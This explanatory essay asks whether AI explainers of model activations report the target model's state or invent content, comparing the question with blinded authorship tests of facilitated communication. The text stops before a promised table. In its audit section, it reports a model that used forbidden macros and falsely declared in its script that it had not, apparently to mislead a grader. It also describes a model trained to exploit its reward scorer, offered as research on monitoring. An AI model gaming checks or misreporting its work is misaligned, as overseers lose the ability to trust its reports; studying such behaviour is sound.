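# Detecting When an AI Explainer Invents What It Claims to Report

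## What it means for an explainer to report or to author

An AI explainer is a language model that describes in ordinary words something it supposedly has access to, such as what another model was computing, why that model answered as it did, or what a person meant by a vague request. The account may come from the thing it describes or from the explainer's own knowledge and expectations, and readers can rarely tell which from the wording alone. Psychologists met the same problem in the 1990s with facilitated communication, in which a helper steadied a disabled person's hand at a keyboard and nobody could be sure which of them was writing the messages. They solved it by controlling what the helper and the disabled person each knew, and researchers now run similar tests on language models.

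Suppose a language model reads a sentence that mentions the United States. A researcher copies the numbers that the model computed while reading, feeds them to a second language model, and asks it to name the country's currency. It answers "the dollar". This correct answer doesn't show that the first model was "thinking of" the dollar. The second model learned about the dollar in its own training, so it could have answered correctly from only a trace of the words "United States" in those numbers. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines facts of this kind, which earlier researchers had used to measure how well such tools work.

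Here the second model is the explainer, and the first is the target, meaning the model or person whose state, reasoning or intent the account is about. An explainer is reporting when the content of its account depends on the target's state, so that changing only that state would change the account. It is authoring when the content comes from its own knowledge, its expectations or cues in the question, and would be the same whatever the target's state. Suppose someone alters the first model so that it associates the United States with the peso, but leaves the sentence unchanged. If the second model now answers "the peso", it is reporting. If it still answers "the dollar", it is authoring, and its original answer was right only because both models had learned the same fact.

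Faithfulness is how accurately an account describes its subject, as opposed to how plausible it sounds. An authored account can be faithful by luck, and a report can be unfaithful if the explainer distorts what it detects. Confabulation is authored content that the explainer presents as a report without intending to deceive. The term comes from neurology, where it describes how patients with memory damage fill the gaps with invented events they believe happened.

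### Why fluency, confidence and sincerity are no guide

Even people without brain damage confabulate about themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers inspected four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, so position strongly affected their choices. When interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

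Another study in the same paper comes closer to testing authorship. Participants read a file on a woman applying for a job and rated her on several traits. The experimenters varied the file's contents (in some versions she had spilled coffee during an interview) to measure how much each fact moved the ratings. The participants' statements about what had influenced them were mostly wrong, and they closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had never read the file and only imagined how such facts would affect them. The exception was intelligence, where both the participants and the outsiders correctly identified what influenced the ratings.

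Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgments using general theories about what influences what, and are right when the theory happens to be right. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought this too sweeping. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they argued that people can accurately report what they are currently attending to, such as when they think aloud while solving a problem. Even if Ericsson and Simon are right, the shoppers' sincerity and confidence did not make their explanations reports. We can leave open the hard question of whether a language model can be sincere, because sincerity would not make its explanation a report either.

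Fluency is an even weaker sign, because a language model writes smooth prose whatever the source of its content. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained explainers to describe the internal states of Anthropic's Claude models. As training went on, the descriptions became more informative but worse written, while the rate of false claims about the text the target had read stayed roughly flat. The team also asked an explainer about a target's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, and it confidently invented an unrelated theory that users choose "C4YOURSELF" because the name is memorable.

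### Three places a statement can come from

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through processing stages called layers, often several dozen of them, and each layer revises every list based on the tokens before it. An activation is the list computed at one layer for one token position. People can't tell what an activation means by reading its numbers. What the model learned in training is stored separately in its weights, the fixed numbers that determine how each layer revises the lists. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, which adjusts the weights and can give the model new facts or habits.

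Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person called Alice. The target reads a text that mentions Alice but not where she comes from, and the explainer is given the target's activations and must name her country of origin. If the target's training included Alice's biography, the activations may carry her country as well as her name. The explainer also has its own knowledge, which may include facts about Alice, or at least about where people with that name tend to live.

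Information counts as privileged only if the target added it, meaning that it is in the target's internal state and not available from its input or output text. Suppose the explainer states that the text is about Alice. That is true, and it may even be a report, since the explainer had to read the name off the activations. But anyone could have learned it by reading the text. It shows only that the target had not discarded the name by that layer, not what the target did with it. If the explainer then names her country from its own memory, the answer combines a reported name with an authored country, and readers cannot tell from the sentence which is which.

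An explainer can mix reporting and authoring more subtly by drawing a conclusion that the target never drew. In a post on explainers of this type, Anthropic gives the example of a target that has noticed various things about a user without combining them into the belief that the user is Irish. An explainer trained to guess users' demographics might combine them itself and say that the target believes the user is Irish. The observations came from the target, but the explainer added the belief, which is what matters to anyone who wants to know how the target will treat Irish users.

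A false statement about the text can also be a true one about the target. In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the target had read a passage about Korean historical records, and the explainer described a reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle that the passage did not mention. The explainer may have made up the reference from the general theme. But reading about Korean records might well have led the target to represent that chronicle, in which case the explainer detected something real and wrongly attributed it to the passage. Checking the passage shows that the claim about it is false, but not which of these happened.

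### How each kind of explainer gets its input

A verbalizer is a language model that takes activations as input and produces text about them. The simplest method is Patchscopes. It takes a single activation from the target model, usually the one at the last token, and writes it into the verbalizer's own computation while the verbalizer processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". If the two models are copies of each other, this needs no training. Otherwise, researchers must first fit a mapping from one model's activations to the other's. They typically insert the activation at every layer in turn and count a success if any output contains the right answer, which gives the verbalizer many chances to guess correctly.

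Latent interpretation tuning, or LIT, fine-tunes the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations. It also supplies much more material, taking the target's activations at a chosen layer for every input token and inserting them at the verbalizer's first layer. The researcher then asks a question in plain language.

Activation oracles extend this approach with more varied training. The researcher writes a question containing placeholder tokens, and the method adds one of the target's activations to the verbalizer's own activations at each placeholder. According to Anthropic, the oracle learns to answer questions about a target under hidden instructions (to act like a pirate, for example), classify texts, and predict the words before or after the point where an activation came from. *Activation Oracles*, a 2026 paper on the method, reports that oracles can recover facts that researchers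 fine-tuned into a target and that appear nowhere in its input. In one task, the target gives hints about a secret word that it must never state, and the researcher asks the oracle what the word is. The oracle was trained using the original model, before it acquired the secret, so authoring can't easily explain a correct answer.

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation without being asked a question about it. Its verbalizer gets a fixed prompt with one activation in place of a special token, and writes four or five short snippets describing that activation. The verbalizer is trained with a second model, the reconstructor, which must rebuild the activation from the snippets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that unprompted statements deserve more weight than answers. Asking an oracle whether the target took the user for a Russian speaker suggests a plausible reply,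 whereas an NLA that mentions Russian was given no such hint. The lack of a question removes one route to authoring, but the verbalizer can still draw on its general knowledge, and the same researchers concede that an NLA could infer things that the activation does not contain. Anthropic's public summary is less guarded, and describes training Claude to "translate its thoughts into human-readable text", which assumes that the verbalizer reports.

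Other explainers don't use activations. A narrator reads a transcript, which may include the prompt and the target's written reasoning, tool use and answer, and produces an account of how the target got there. It can report only what the transcript records of the target's state. It must infer the rest from how models, or people, usually arrive at such answers.

When a model states a user's intent, the target of the explanation is a person. Someone types "make this shorter", and the model, seeing only the request and perhaps the earlier conversation, writes that the user wants a version that fits on a slide. The information needed to check this is in the user's head. Researchers can ask the user, which they can't do with an activation, but the stocking shoppers are a reason not to assume that people always report their own motives correctly.

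### Verbalizers in use

At least one large developer already uses verbalizers in its safety work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) describes how the priorities of Anthropic's team for studying model internals changed over the past year. The team had long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work, part by part, but it now puts more of its effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that models' written reasoning may soon become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore sees a more urgent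 need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly, as verbalizers do, although the team does not yet consider such methods reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Anthropic had already used NLAs in 2026 to audit models before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts and found that the NLA's descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model began writing in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The team suspected the cause was training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses had not, and later found such examples. In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model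 gave 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate technique for tracing which internal features drive an output supported this.

The evidence from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview is thinner. The instructions for a task forbade macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. According to the NLA, the model was reasoning about a grader and meant the line to mislead the grader, though it had written no such reasoning. That may well be right, but a person who saw only the instructions and the script could easily guess the same motive. Presumably a verbalizer could too, if it had picked up the same information from the activations.

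Because of this uncertainty, the auditors read the descriptions for recurring themes, give little weight to single details, and treat what they find as hypotheses to check by other means. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a practice audit on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model had learned of those flaws from documents about a fictitious Oxford study. AI agents equipped with an NLA could find the root of the problem without seeing the model's training data, and the NLA sometimes even named the Oxford study, though its own training texts did not include the documents about it. However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so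 its weights already held the same knowledge. The source of the name may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what is wrong with the model, but the name is much weaker evidence that the verbalizer was reading the model's activations, since the verbalizer could have produced it from its own weights.

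## How blinded tests showed who was writing in facilitated communication

In facilitated communication (FC), a helper, called a facilitator, supports the hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder of someone who speaks little or not at all while that person points to letters on a keyboard or printed board. Most people who used it had autism, cerebral palsy or an intellectual disability. The facilitator was supposed to steady the person's movements, hold back impulsive pointing, give encouragement, and withdraw the physical support as the person improved. As with the name of the Oxford study, a correct answer could come from either the facilitator or the person pointing.

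### How the method spread, and the harm it did

Rosemary Crossley, an Australian advocate for disabled people, began using the technique in the 1970s with teenagers who had cerebral palsy. Many of her clients had too little control of their hands to use sign language or ordinary communication aids. Douglas Biklen, a professor of special education at Syracuse University, saw the technique on a visit to Australia and introduced it to the United States. It spread quickly there, especially among families of autistic children, as Viadero reported in *Whose Voice Is It, Anyway?* (1994).

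Children whom schools had classed as severely disabled now seemed to type fluent sentences. Biklen's explanation was that they had developmental dyspraxia, a difficulty in starting or stopping voluntary movements, so they understood language well and needed help only with their hands. In 1991 he and colleagues described 22 users in an article whose title quoted one of their messages, "I AMN NOT A UTISTIVC ON THJE TYP". Their evidence that the users wrote the messages was the unusual spellings and phrases, the differences in how people moved, and the occasional fact that the facilitator supposedly did not know. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, object that typing itself can produce odd spellings, and that a surprising fact is only anecdotal evidence unless someone has controlled who knew it.

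The anecdotes were still persuasive. Arthur Schawlow, a Nobel laureate in physics whose autistic son used FC, told Viadero that his son once came to him and correctly reported that a sink was overflowing in another room. Parents said their children typed things that the adults had no way of knowing. By 1993, 38 states had FC networks, and millions of dollars of public money were going to facilitators in schools and adult centres, according to a passage from the television documentary *Prisoners of Silence* quoted in NZ Skeptics' *Has FC Changed since the early 1990s?* (2025).

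Some of the messages were accusations. In 1991 the 14-year-old daughter of Mark Storch, a teacher in New York State, typed with a facilitator's help that he had raped her more than 200 times. County officials tried to remove her from his custody and kept trying after a physical examination found no signs of abuse. She also accused her two grandfathers, who had both been dead for years, when typing with a different facilitator. The family court judge refused to admit the typed messages as evidence, and the county dropped the charges after ten months, by which time Storch had spent more than $100,000 on lawyers.

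Viadero reported that Biklen's centre at Syracuse had counted at least 22 such cases that had become public since 1990. Most had not held up in court, but six had ended in convictions or guilty pleas. One survey found that 13 percent of students using FC had made an accusation of sexual abuse, about the same as the share of people who report having been sexually abused in general surveys. So one can't assume that every accusation was false. But if the facilitator wrote the message, it is no evidence of whether the child was abused, and it would not better protect a child who was.

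People also relied on FC to establish sexual consent. Anna Stubblefield, a philosophy professor at Rutgers University–Newark, had sex with a man with severe cerebral palsy and believed he had consented through FC. A New Jersey jury convicted her of sexual assault in 2015. An appeal court overturned the verdict, and she later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

### Controlling what each person knows

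An authorship test controls what each person at the keyboard knows and checks whose information appears in the typing. Watching the pair type or studying the text afterwards doesn't reveal who is choosing the letters. Researchers ran these tests in three main ways.

In the simplest test, the researcher shows the disabled person a cup that the facilitator can't see and asks the person to type its name. If "cup" appears, the facilitator is unlikely to have supplied it. If gibberish appears, the result is harder to interpret, because the person may not know the word or may be having a bad day. Researchers therefore add matched trials, in which both people see the cup. If a pair types "cup" on matched trials but fails when the facilitator can't see the cup, the pair can evidently do the task as long as the facilitator knows the answer.

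Researchers learn more by showing the two people different things without telling them. The person might see a cup while the facilitator sees a bus, each believing that the other sees the same picture. A wrong answer can then be informative too, because "cup" points to the disabled person and "bus" to the facilitator. In an Australian abuse case, Hudson, Melita and Arnold (1993) used headphones to put questions to the facilitator and the disabled person separately, and the correct answers were to the questions the facilitator had heard. *Controlled Studies*, a list on a website run by critics of FC, includes this case among the several dozen it summarises.

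The third method, message passing, is closer to ordinary conversation. The person does or hears something while the facilitator is out of the room, and the facilitator then returns and asks about it. Moore, Donovan and Hudson (1993) had five people do activities and then talk about them through a facilitator who hadn't been present. None of the conversations contained evidence that the disabled person was the author. Simon, Toll and Whitehair (1994) used ordinary school activities and gave the facilitators sometimes accurate and sometimes inaccurate information about what the student had been doing.

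Guessing can distort the results of any of these designs. In a study by Cabay (1994), 95 percent of answers were correct when the facilitators knew which item was being presented. When they didn't, 19 percent were still correct, because the facilitators knew the possible items and could guess among them. A few correct answers therefore mean little unless the set of possible items is large or the researcher has worked out how often guessing would succeed.

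### The O.D. Heck experiment

The best-known test was run by people who expected FC to pass. In 1991 staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center, a state institution in Schenectady, New York, enthusiastically took up the method. Three of them trained through Syracuse University and taught their colleagues, and the staff were soon facilitating 25 people with autism. Douglas Wheeler, John Jacobson, Raymond Paglieri and Allen Schwartz designed a study to provide objective evidence that the messages were genuine, and published it in 1993. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on the critics' website, describes how they went about it.

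The researchers chose 12 people with autism who, according to their facilitators, could reliably type at least single words with support. Nine of them reportedly typed full sentences or held long conversations. The nine facilitators, five professionals and four care workers, all firmly believed in the method. They told the participants that the purpose was to show others that FC was real, and asked for their help. All 12 agreed through FC. Because nobody had yet validated consent given this way, the researchers also obtained permission from parents, guardians or a committee.

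The facilitators helped make the test easy. They let the participants get used to the room and the table, picked pictures of everyday objects, kept the sessions short and took breaks when someone seemed restless. A screen kept each person from seeing the other's picture, but both could see the keyboard and each other. In one condition, only the participant saw a picture and typed with the facilitator's support. In another, the facilitator could encourage the participant verbally but not touch them. In the last, both people saw pictures simultaneously, sometimes the same one and sometimes different ones.

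Judges unfamiliar with FC scored the typing and found no clearly correct answer to the participant's picture in 180 trials. The 180 presumably leave out the trials on which both people saw the same picture, since Saloviita and colleagues, summarizing the experiment, say that the pairs typed the right name on those. On the other trials the participants typed a good deal, including spontaneous remarks between tasks. Some of it was unintelligible, some consisted of properly spelled words that matched neither picture, and some named what was on the facilitator's card. According to the study's abstract, as reproduced by SUNY Cortland, the only "correct" labels when the pictures differed were for pictures that the facilitators had seen and the participants had not.

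This last result matters more than the zero. Nerves, fatigue or a poor choice of pictures could explain why participants failed, but not why someone looking at a cup would type the name of an object that only the facilitator could see. Wheeler and colleagues wrote that they could only call their finding "facilitator control".

### Eleven children in two Finnish schools

Twenty-one years later, Saloviita and colleagues published a test designed to address complaints that proponents had made in the meantime. One complaint was that failures in a few selected cases could not rule out success elsewhere, so the researchers tested every regular FC user in two schools in a Finnish city. The 11 children were aged 7 to 15 and had autism, Down syndrome or other intellectual disabilities. They had used FC for one to three years, and school staff considered six of them to be of normal or even superior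 intelligence based on the typed messages.

The schools' speech therapist, whom the children already knew, ran the tests in sessions that resembled ordinary speech therapy. The schools chose the facilitators they considered most successful. The therapist held the material out of the facilitators' sight or asked them to close their eyes while the child looked at it. With no screen, a facilitator could have peeked, but that would have made FC look better, so peeking can't explain a failure.

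In the first task, the therapist took small objects out of a bag and the child typed their names. The answers were correct 88 percent of the time when the facilitator could see the object, but only 2 percent of the time when the facilitator couldn't, even though the researchers had chosen objects that were familiar to the children. When the researchers used the same objects again and let the facilitators see them, the children's typed answers were correct.

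The next test used pictures. The children saw a car, a train, a cup and a glass, while each facilitator had a sheet of pictures that included a woman eating a sandwich and a man at a bus stop. All 34 answers were wrong. Ten were nonsense, and of the 24 that made sense, 13 contained something from the facilitator's pictures. One answer was "bus, person stands at the bus stop".

In the next task, the facilitator saw a single word that loosely fitted the child's picture. For a picture of a rabbit asleep in a cage, the word was "sleeps". Four of the eight answers mentioned sleeping, but none mentioned a rabbit or a cage. Four mentioned a girl, who was neither in the picture nor on the facilitator's sheet. One child typed, without a spelling mistake, that a girl was sleeping in bed and that it was night. The facilitators apparently built a plausible scene around the cue. For a turtle under a leaf,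 with "leaf" as the cue, the same child typed that a man was reading the newspaper. The Finnish word *lehti* means both "leaf" and "newspaper", so the facilitator had evidently read the cue as "newspaper", which anyone looking at the turtle would have had no reason to do.

In the reading task, child and facilitator each received a slip of paper with a word or two on it. When the slips matched, the right word appeared in 18 of 28 answers. When they differed, the child's text appeared, fully or partly, in 2 of 72 answers, and the facilitator's in 35. Overall, the pairs were right in 81 of 100 trials when the facilitator knew the answer, and in 3 of 190 when the facilitator didn't know it or couldn't see the keyboard. Even those three are doubtful. One was "pocket knife". That object had already appeared twice in the testing, and the same pair had just typed its name in response to a ball.

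The therapist also asked the children to type their own names while the facilitators kept their eyes closed. The facilitators knew the names but could not see the keys, and none of the children managed it. Then she quietly turned the keyboard face down. Two children turned it back over, but the other seven kept tapping the blank side while the facilitators, eyes still shut, guided their hands.

The two children who could already write a little did worse with FC. One wrote "Teddy eats honey" correctly without help, but with a facilitator produced strings such as "ollo illoillo oppi" for the same picture. The other could write his name with a pen, but typed "gåujy" when his facilitator's eyes were closed. The tests examined who wrote particular messages, not the children's abilities, and in these two cases FC hid skills the children had. When the researchers reported the results, the special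 school stopped using FC and the other school carried on.

### What the reviewers concluded

Mark Mostert reviewed the research in *Facilitated communication since 1995* (2001) and agreed with earlier reviewers that proponents' claims were largely unsubstantiated. He found that FC had no support in studies that kept information from the facilitator, while studies without this control found that it worked. Saloviita and colleagues saw the same split in the research published after 1999. In a single paper, Emerson, Grayson and Griffiths (2001) reported that FC failed their controlled trials and then defended it on the basis of clinical experience.

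In 2014 a committee of the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, the professional body for people who work on communication aids, published a review, *Facilitated communication and authorship*. Ralf Schlosser and the other members sorted the literature into experiments on authorship, descriptions of facilitated texts, and anecdotes, and used only the experiments to decide who was writing. They found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". Four years later Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, screened 134 papers and found no new authorship experiments. They did find three interview studies, which assumed that the disabled people had written the answers, and 15 commentaries, 14 of them critical. By then at least 19 professional and advocacy organisations had warned against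 the method.

Schlosser co-wrote both the 2014 and the 2018 review, so they aren't independent readings of the evidence. But the experiments they cover came from many teams in several countries, and some of those teams started out believing that facilitated communication worked.

### Why the facilitators did not know

The usual explanation for the facilitators' behavior is the ideomotor effect, in which expecting or thinking of a movement makes the muscles carry it out without the person intending or noticing it. The same effect moves the pointer on a Ouija board while each player believes someone else is pushing. In FC, a facilitator who expects a "c" slightly presses, resists or redirects the other person's hand until it reaches the "c", but feels only that the hand went there. The studies found no evidence that facilitators were pretending.

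Kezuka (1997) attached a strain gauge to the apparatus connecting a facilitator with a disabled person and recorded force from the facilitator around the correct key. She then found that people without disabilities could also be steered to the right keys through a rod, and that touch alone was enough. Edelson, Rimland and colleagues (1998) replaced the human helper with a mechanical hand support, which should have worked about as well if users needed only steadying. All six participants scored above chance with a facilitator, but none could type with the device.

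The psychologists Daniel Wegner, Valerie Fuller and Betsy Sparrow (2003) asked why facilitators credit someone else with their own answers. As *Controlled Studies* summarises their experiments, students were first asked to answer easy yes-or-no questions at random. They answered correctly well above chance, and were only partly aware that their knowledge was affecting their answers. In a later experiment, students acted as facilitators for a partner who, they believed, was also hearing the questions. The partner, who was working with the experimenters, heard nothing. This amounts to a blank trial, in which the supposed author has no relevant information, so any specific answer must come from somewhere else. The facilitators still answered the easy questions much better than the hard ones, and said that the partner had considerably influenced the answers. Those who believed in FC credited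 the partner with more influence, and a film favourable to FC made people more likely to believe in it.

A person in this position gets no warning from the messages. Wheeler and colleagues remarked that facilitated text was unlikely to ever contradict the assumptions behind FC. One of the boys in the Finnish study couldn't type his own name when the facilitator's eyes were closed. In the pilot test, someone asked him why he didn't type with everybody, and he answered through his facilitator that not everyone could do it and that he wanted to be sure he was understood correctly.

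Facilitators reacted differently to the evidence. *Interviews with former facilitators*, another page on the critics' website, recounts that those at O.D. Heck were devastated and then spoke publicly against the method. In 1993, Bligh and Kupperman described a case in which a child was taken from home after typed accusations against the mother's fiancé. Their test showed that the accusations came from the facilitator, and the court dismissed the charges. The facilitator remained convinced and kept using FC in her classroom.

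Janyce Boynton was a speech clinician in Maine. With her as facilitator, a nonspeaking teenage girl had typed accusations of sexual abuse against members of her own family. Howard Shane, a specialist in communication aids, tested the pair by sometimes showing them the same material and sometimes not. The typed answers matched what Boynton had seen. She concluded that she had unknowingly written all of the girl's messages, including the accusations, and she stopped using facilitated communication. Saloviita and colleagues cite her 2012 article, subtitled *Confessions of a former facilitator*, as evidence that facilitators are unaware of their role and surprised to learn of it. She has since become one of the method's most active critics.

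### The proponents' objections

Biklen first responded that the tests came too soon. He told Viadero that nobody tests a child's reading two weeks after teaching the child to read. This was fair for beginners, but the participants at O.D. Heck already used FC for conversation, and the Finnish children had up to three years' practice.

He and others also argued that controlled tests are unnatural and hostile, and that anxious people perform badly. To address this, Michael Eberlin and his colleagues waited until 21 students had formed relationships with their facilitators. They asked the students about feelings and autism as well as the names of objects, while the facilitators wore headphones playing white noise. None of the students showed unexpected skills, and Eberlin told Viadero that he had hoped for the opposite result. The Finnish study went further, using a familiar tester in a familiar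 room with no equipment. A better reply to the objection is that a nervous child should do badly on matched trials too, yet the children did well on them in the same sessions. Saloviita and colleagues saw no difference in the children's behaviour between trials where the facilitator knew the answer and trials where the facilitator didn't.

A more specific proposal is that users had trouble finding words. Many people with brain damage or developmental disabilities can recognise a cup but fail to produce the word "cup" on demand, and Schawlow, too, thought that naming under stress was too much to ask of some users. Saloviita and colleagues accepted rough spellings and related words, and in the rabbit task any reasonable description of the scene would have counted. Results were still no better than for plain naming. Vazquez (1995) tested the idea directly and found that users produced fluent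 but irrelevant phrases, which trouble finding words would not explain. One person who was shown a banana typed "little green garbage truck".

Schawlow also complained that different pictures might distract the facilitators. But in the Finnish object task the facilitators had no picture of their own, and accuracy was still 2 percent.

The positive result that proponents cite most is from Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham (1996), who asked students to communicate single words that their facilitators hadn't seen. They reported that some students could do this after weeks of practice with the procedure, which would mean that earlier testers had given up too early. Mostert's 2001 review examined two studies that claimed to support FC with control procedures and rejected both claims. Saloviita and colleagues surveyed the controlled message-passing studies published from 1999 onward and found that all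 of them went against FC. Scattered successes in other studies have not held up either. Simon, Toll and Whitehair at first thought that two of their seven students might have passed on information unknown to the facilitator. When they retested one of these students, FC produced no valid message, while the student scored 100 percent by exchanging picture cards and preferred that method.

No number of failed tests can prove that FC has never worked for anyone. Bernard Rimland, the director of the Autism Research Institute, counted 304 participants in the studies published by the start of 1994, of whom 11 showed some sign of communicating. Someone could be a genuine exception, but they would need to pass a blinded test to show it. Viadero also cites the Syracuse centre's claim that about a dozen students had learned to type without a facilitator. That would be real communication if nobody was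 cueing them, but it would not show who wrote their earlier, facilitated messages.

Because message-passing tests kept failing to support facilitated communication, proponents turned to other kinds of evidence. In a study published in 2020, Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, fitted nine nonspeaking autistic people with head-mounted eye trackers while an assistant held up a letterboard. According to *Critiques of Pro FC Articles*, they pointed to about one letter a second and usually looked at each letter before pointing to it. Jaswal concluded that they were spelling their own thoughts. Katharine Beals, a linguist, replied in 2021 that the board was moving, so its holder could guide the choice of letter, and that the design didn't properly test authorship. The second objection seems more serious to me because it would apply even to a fixed board. A cue that guides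 the hand to a letter can guide the eyes there first, so the recordings show that the person looked at the letter but not who chose it.

### Rapid Prompting and Spelling to Communicate

Jaswal's participants used variants of FC called the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate. In these, the helper holds or positions the letterboard and encourages the person with words and gestures, but doesn't hold the person's hand. A helper can influence someone without touching them, though proponents regard the lack of touch as a fundamental difference from the original form. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse stopped tapping when the questioner unknowingly relaxed, and that it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

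Some autistic advocates find the comparison insulting. The Thinking Person's Guide to Autism also accuses the sceptics of contradicting themselves, since they claim both that helpers cue the right letters and that spellers don't point where helpers say they do. Both claims can be true, because a helper might cue some letters and misread others. Authorship could still be in question even if both were false.

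Who is writing in the newer variants of facilitated communication remains an open question because hardly anyone has tested it. *Rapid prompting method and autism spectrum disorder* (Schlosser, Hemsley and colleagues, 2019) looked for controlled evidence that Rapid Prompting works and found no study that met its criteria. *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser, Shane and colleagues, 2026) searched only for tests of authorship, across all the newer variants, and also found none. That search turned up 5,856 publications that mention the methods, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. One message-passing study came close to publication in 2018. Its abstract reported both blinded and unblinded tests and no evidence of authentic communication, but the mother who served as facilitator withdrew her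 consent, saying that her identity had been compromised, and the study never appeared in the journal.

Schlosser agrees that an empty review is not a negative result. But in *Empty Reviews are not Context-Free* he argues that it doesn't justify neutrality about the newer methods, because a closely related method has failed its tests and a helper's words could replace the person's own. He advises against using the newer methods until someone has tested them. This is a judgement about risk, so the case for it is stronger when the message is a decision about medical treatment or an accusation of abuse than when it is a child's choice of lunch.

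Jaswal considers the 2026 review's criteria too narrow because they excluded eye tracking, movement analysis and studies of writing style. Advocates also say that message-passing tests are unethical and make spellers anxious. In a January 2026 commentary, Jaswal and his co-authors wrote that further message-passing studies were "not what we have in mind". David Amaral, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, who invited the commentary as the journal's editor, thinks some autistic people may benefit from these methods, particularly those who go on to spell independently. He still calls message passing a very reasonable way to check, provided researchers test enough people to see whether the methods work for some and not for others.

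Meanwhile, the methods are gaining official support. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, appointed two spellers to the federal government's autism advisory panel in January 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the panel passed a resolution in April calling "robust" communications programmes essential, and that the wording came from one of the spellers. The same spring, *Upward Bound*, a book credited to an autistic man whose mother helps him with a letterboard, became a *New York Times* bestseller.

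## How the same test works on an AI explainer

Hemsley and colleagues say the gold standard for testing facilitated communication is to keep each of the two people from knowing what the other has been shown. This is harder with an AI explainer, because it can use everything it learned in training on every trial and may pick up more from the researcher's question. Researchers therefore have to start by listing what the explainer could draw on besides the target.

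### The definition

Let T be the target's private content on a given trial, such as a secret word that researchers trained it to keep. Let S be everything else the explainer has, including its own weights, the wording of the question and any transcript. R is the account it gives. The explainer is reporting only if R varies with T while S stays fixed. Information theory has a measure for this, the conditional mutual information of R and T given S, which must be above zero:

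I(R;T|S) = H(T|S) − H(T|R,S) > 0

H is uncertainty measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An onlooker who knows everything in S but not the target's secret has uncertainty H(T|S) about the secret before reading the account and H(T|R,S) afterwards. The difference is what they learned about the target from the account. Suppose researchers make the target associate the United States with the dollar on half the trials and the peso on the rest, and nothing in S reveals which. An explainer that always names the target's currency supplies one bit, while one that always says "the dollar" supplies none, even though it is right half the time.

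If S already settles T, the onlooker has no uncertainty about T to reduce, so the measure is zero however the explainer works. This happens when the text mentions the United States and both models learned the same currency for it. Because the trial would give zero even if the explainer were reporting T, the result isn't evidence that it invented its answer. Researchers therefore have to vary T themselves, preferably at random, because a cue that was present before a random choice can't track its outcome.

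The test is stricter if S includes the text that the target read and wrote, because then only privileged information counts. Without that text in S, an explainer can pass by recovering the words from the activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applies the stricter standard to models that describe their own states, and requires their reports to draw on information in their internal states that the input alone doesn't provide.

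Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, hold part of S fixed by taking activations from identical words that followed different earlier text. They then check whether an oracle's answers differ meaningfully. If they do, the oracle is using more than the words at those positions, but it may still be recovering the earlier text, which also leaves traces in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, come closer to the strict test. They trained copies of a model to keep a word such as "leaf" or "moon" secret, and in one condition had them write controlled or uninformative text. Because that text revealed little about the secret word, a correct answer had to come from the activations or from luck.

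The measure is easy to calculate when the account is one of ten possible words, but not when it is a paragraph. *Conditional probing* (2021) offers a practical substitute. It trains one simple classifier on some baseline information plus a model's internal representation, trains another with zeros in place of the representation, and subtracts the second score from the first. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) does something similar with written explanations. One evaluator model receives an empty explanation that merely restates the question and answer, and a second also receives the real explanation. The score is the log probability the second assigns to the answer minus the log probability the first assigns. REV measures whether an explanation adds support for an answer, which an invented explanation can do very well. To test for reporting, a researcher would instead have a reader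 model predict T from S alone, and then from S and R together.

That reader must be at least as good at drawing inferences as the explainer. *Conditional probing* notes that computation can create usable information for a limited reader by making something easier to predict. If an explainer works out from the transcript that a user is Irish, a weaker reader will learn this from the account even though the information didn't come from the target.

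### What reporters and authors would answer

Suppose the target's secret is one of ten words, and the researcher can plant a word in the explainer with a hint in the question or by fine-tuning. The table shows what different explainers would output.

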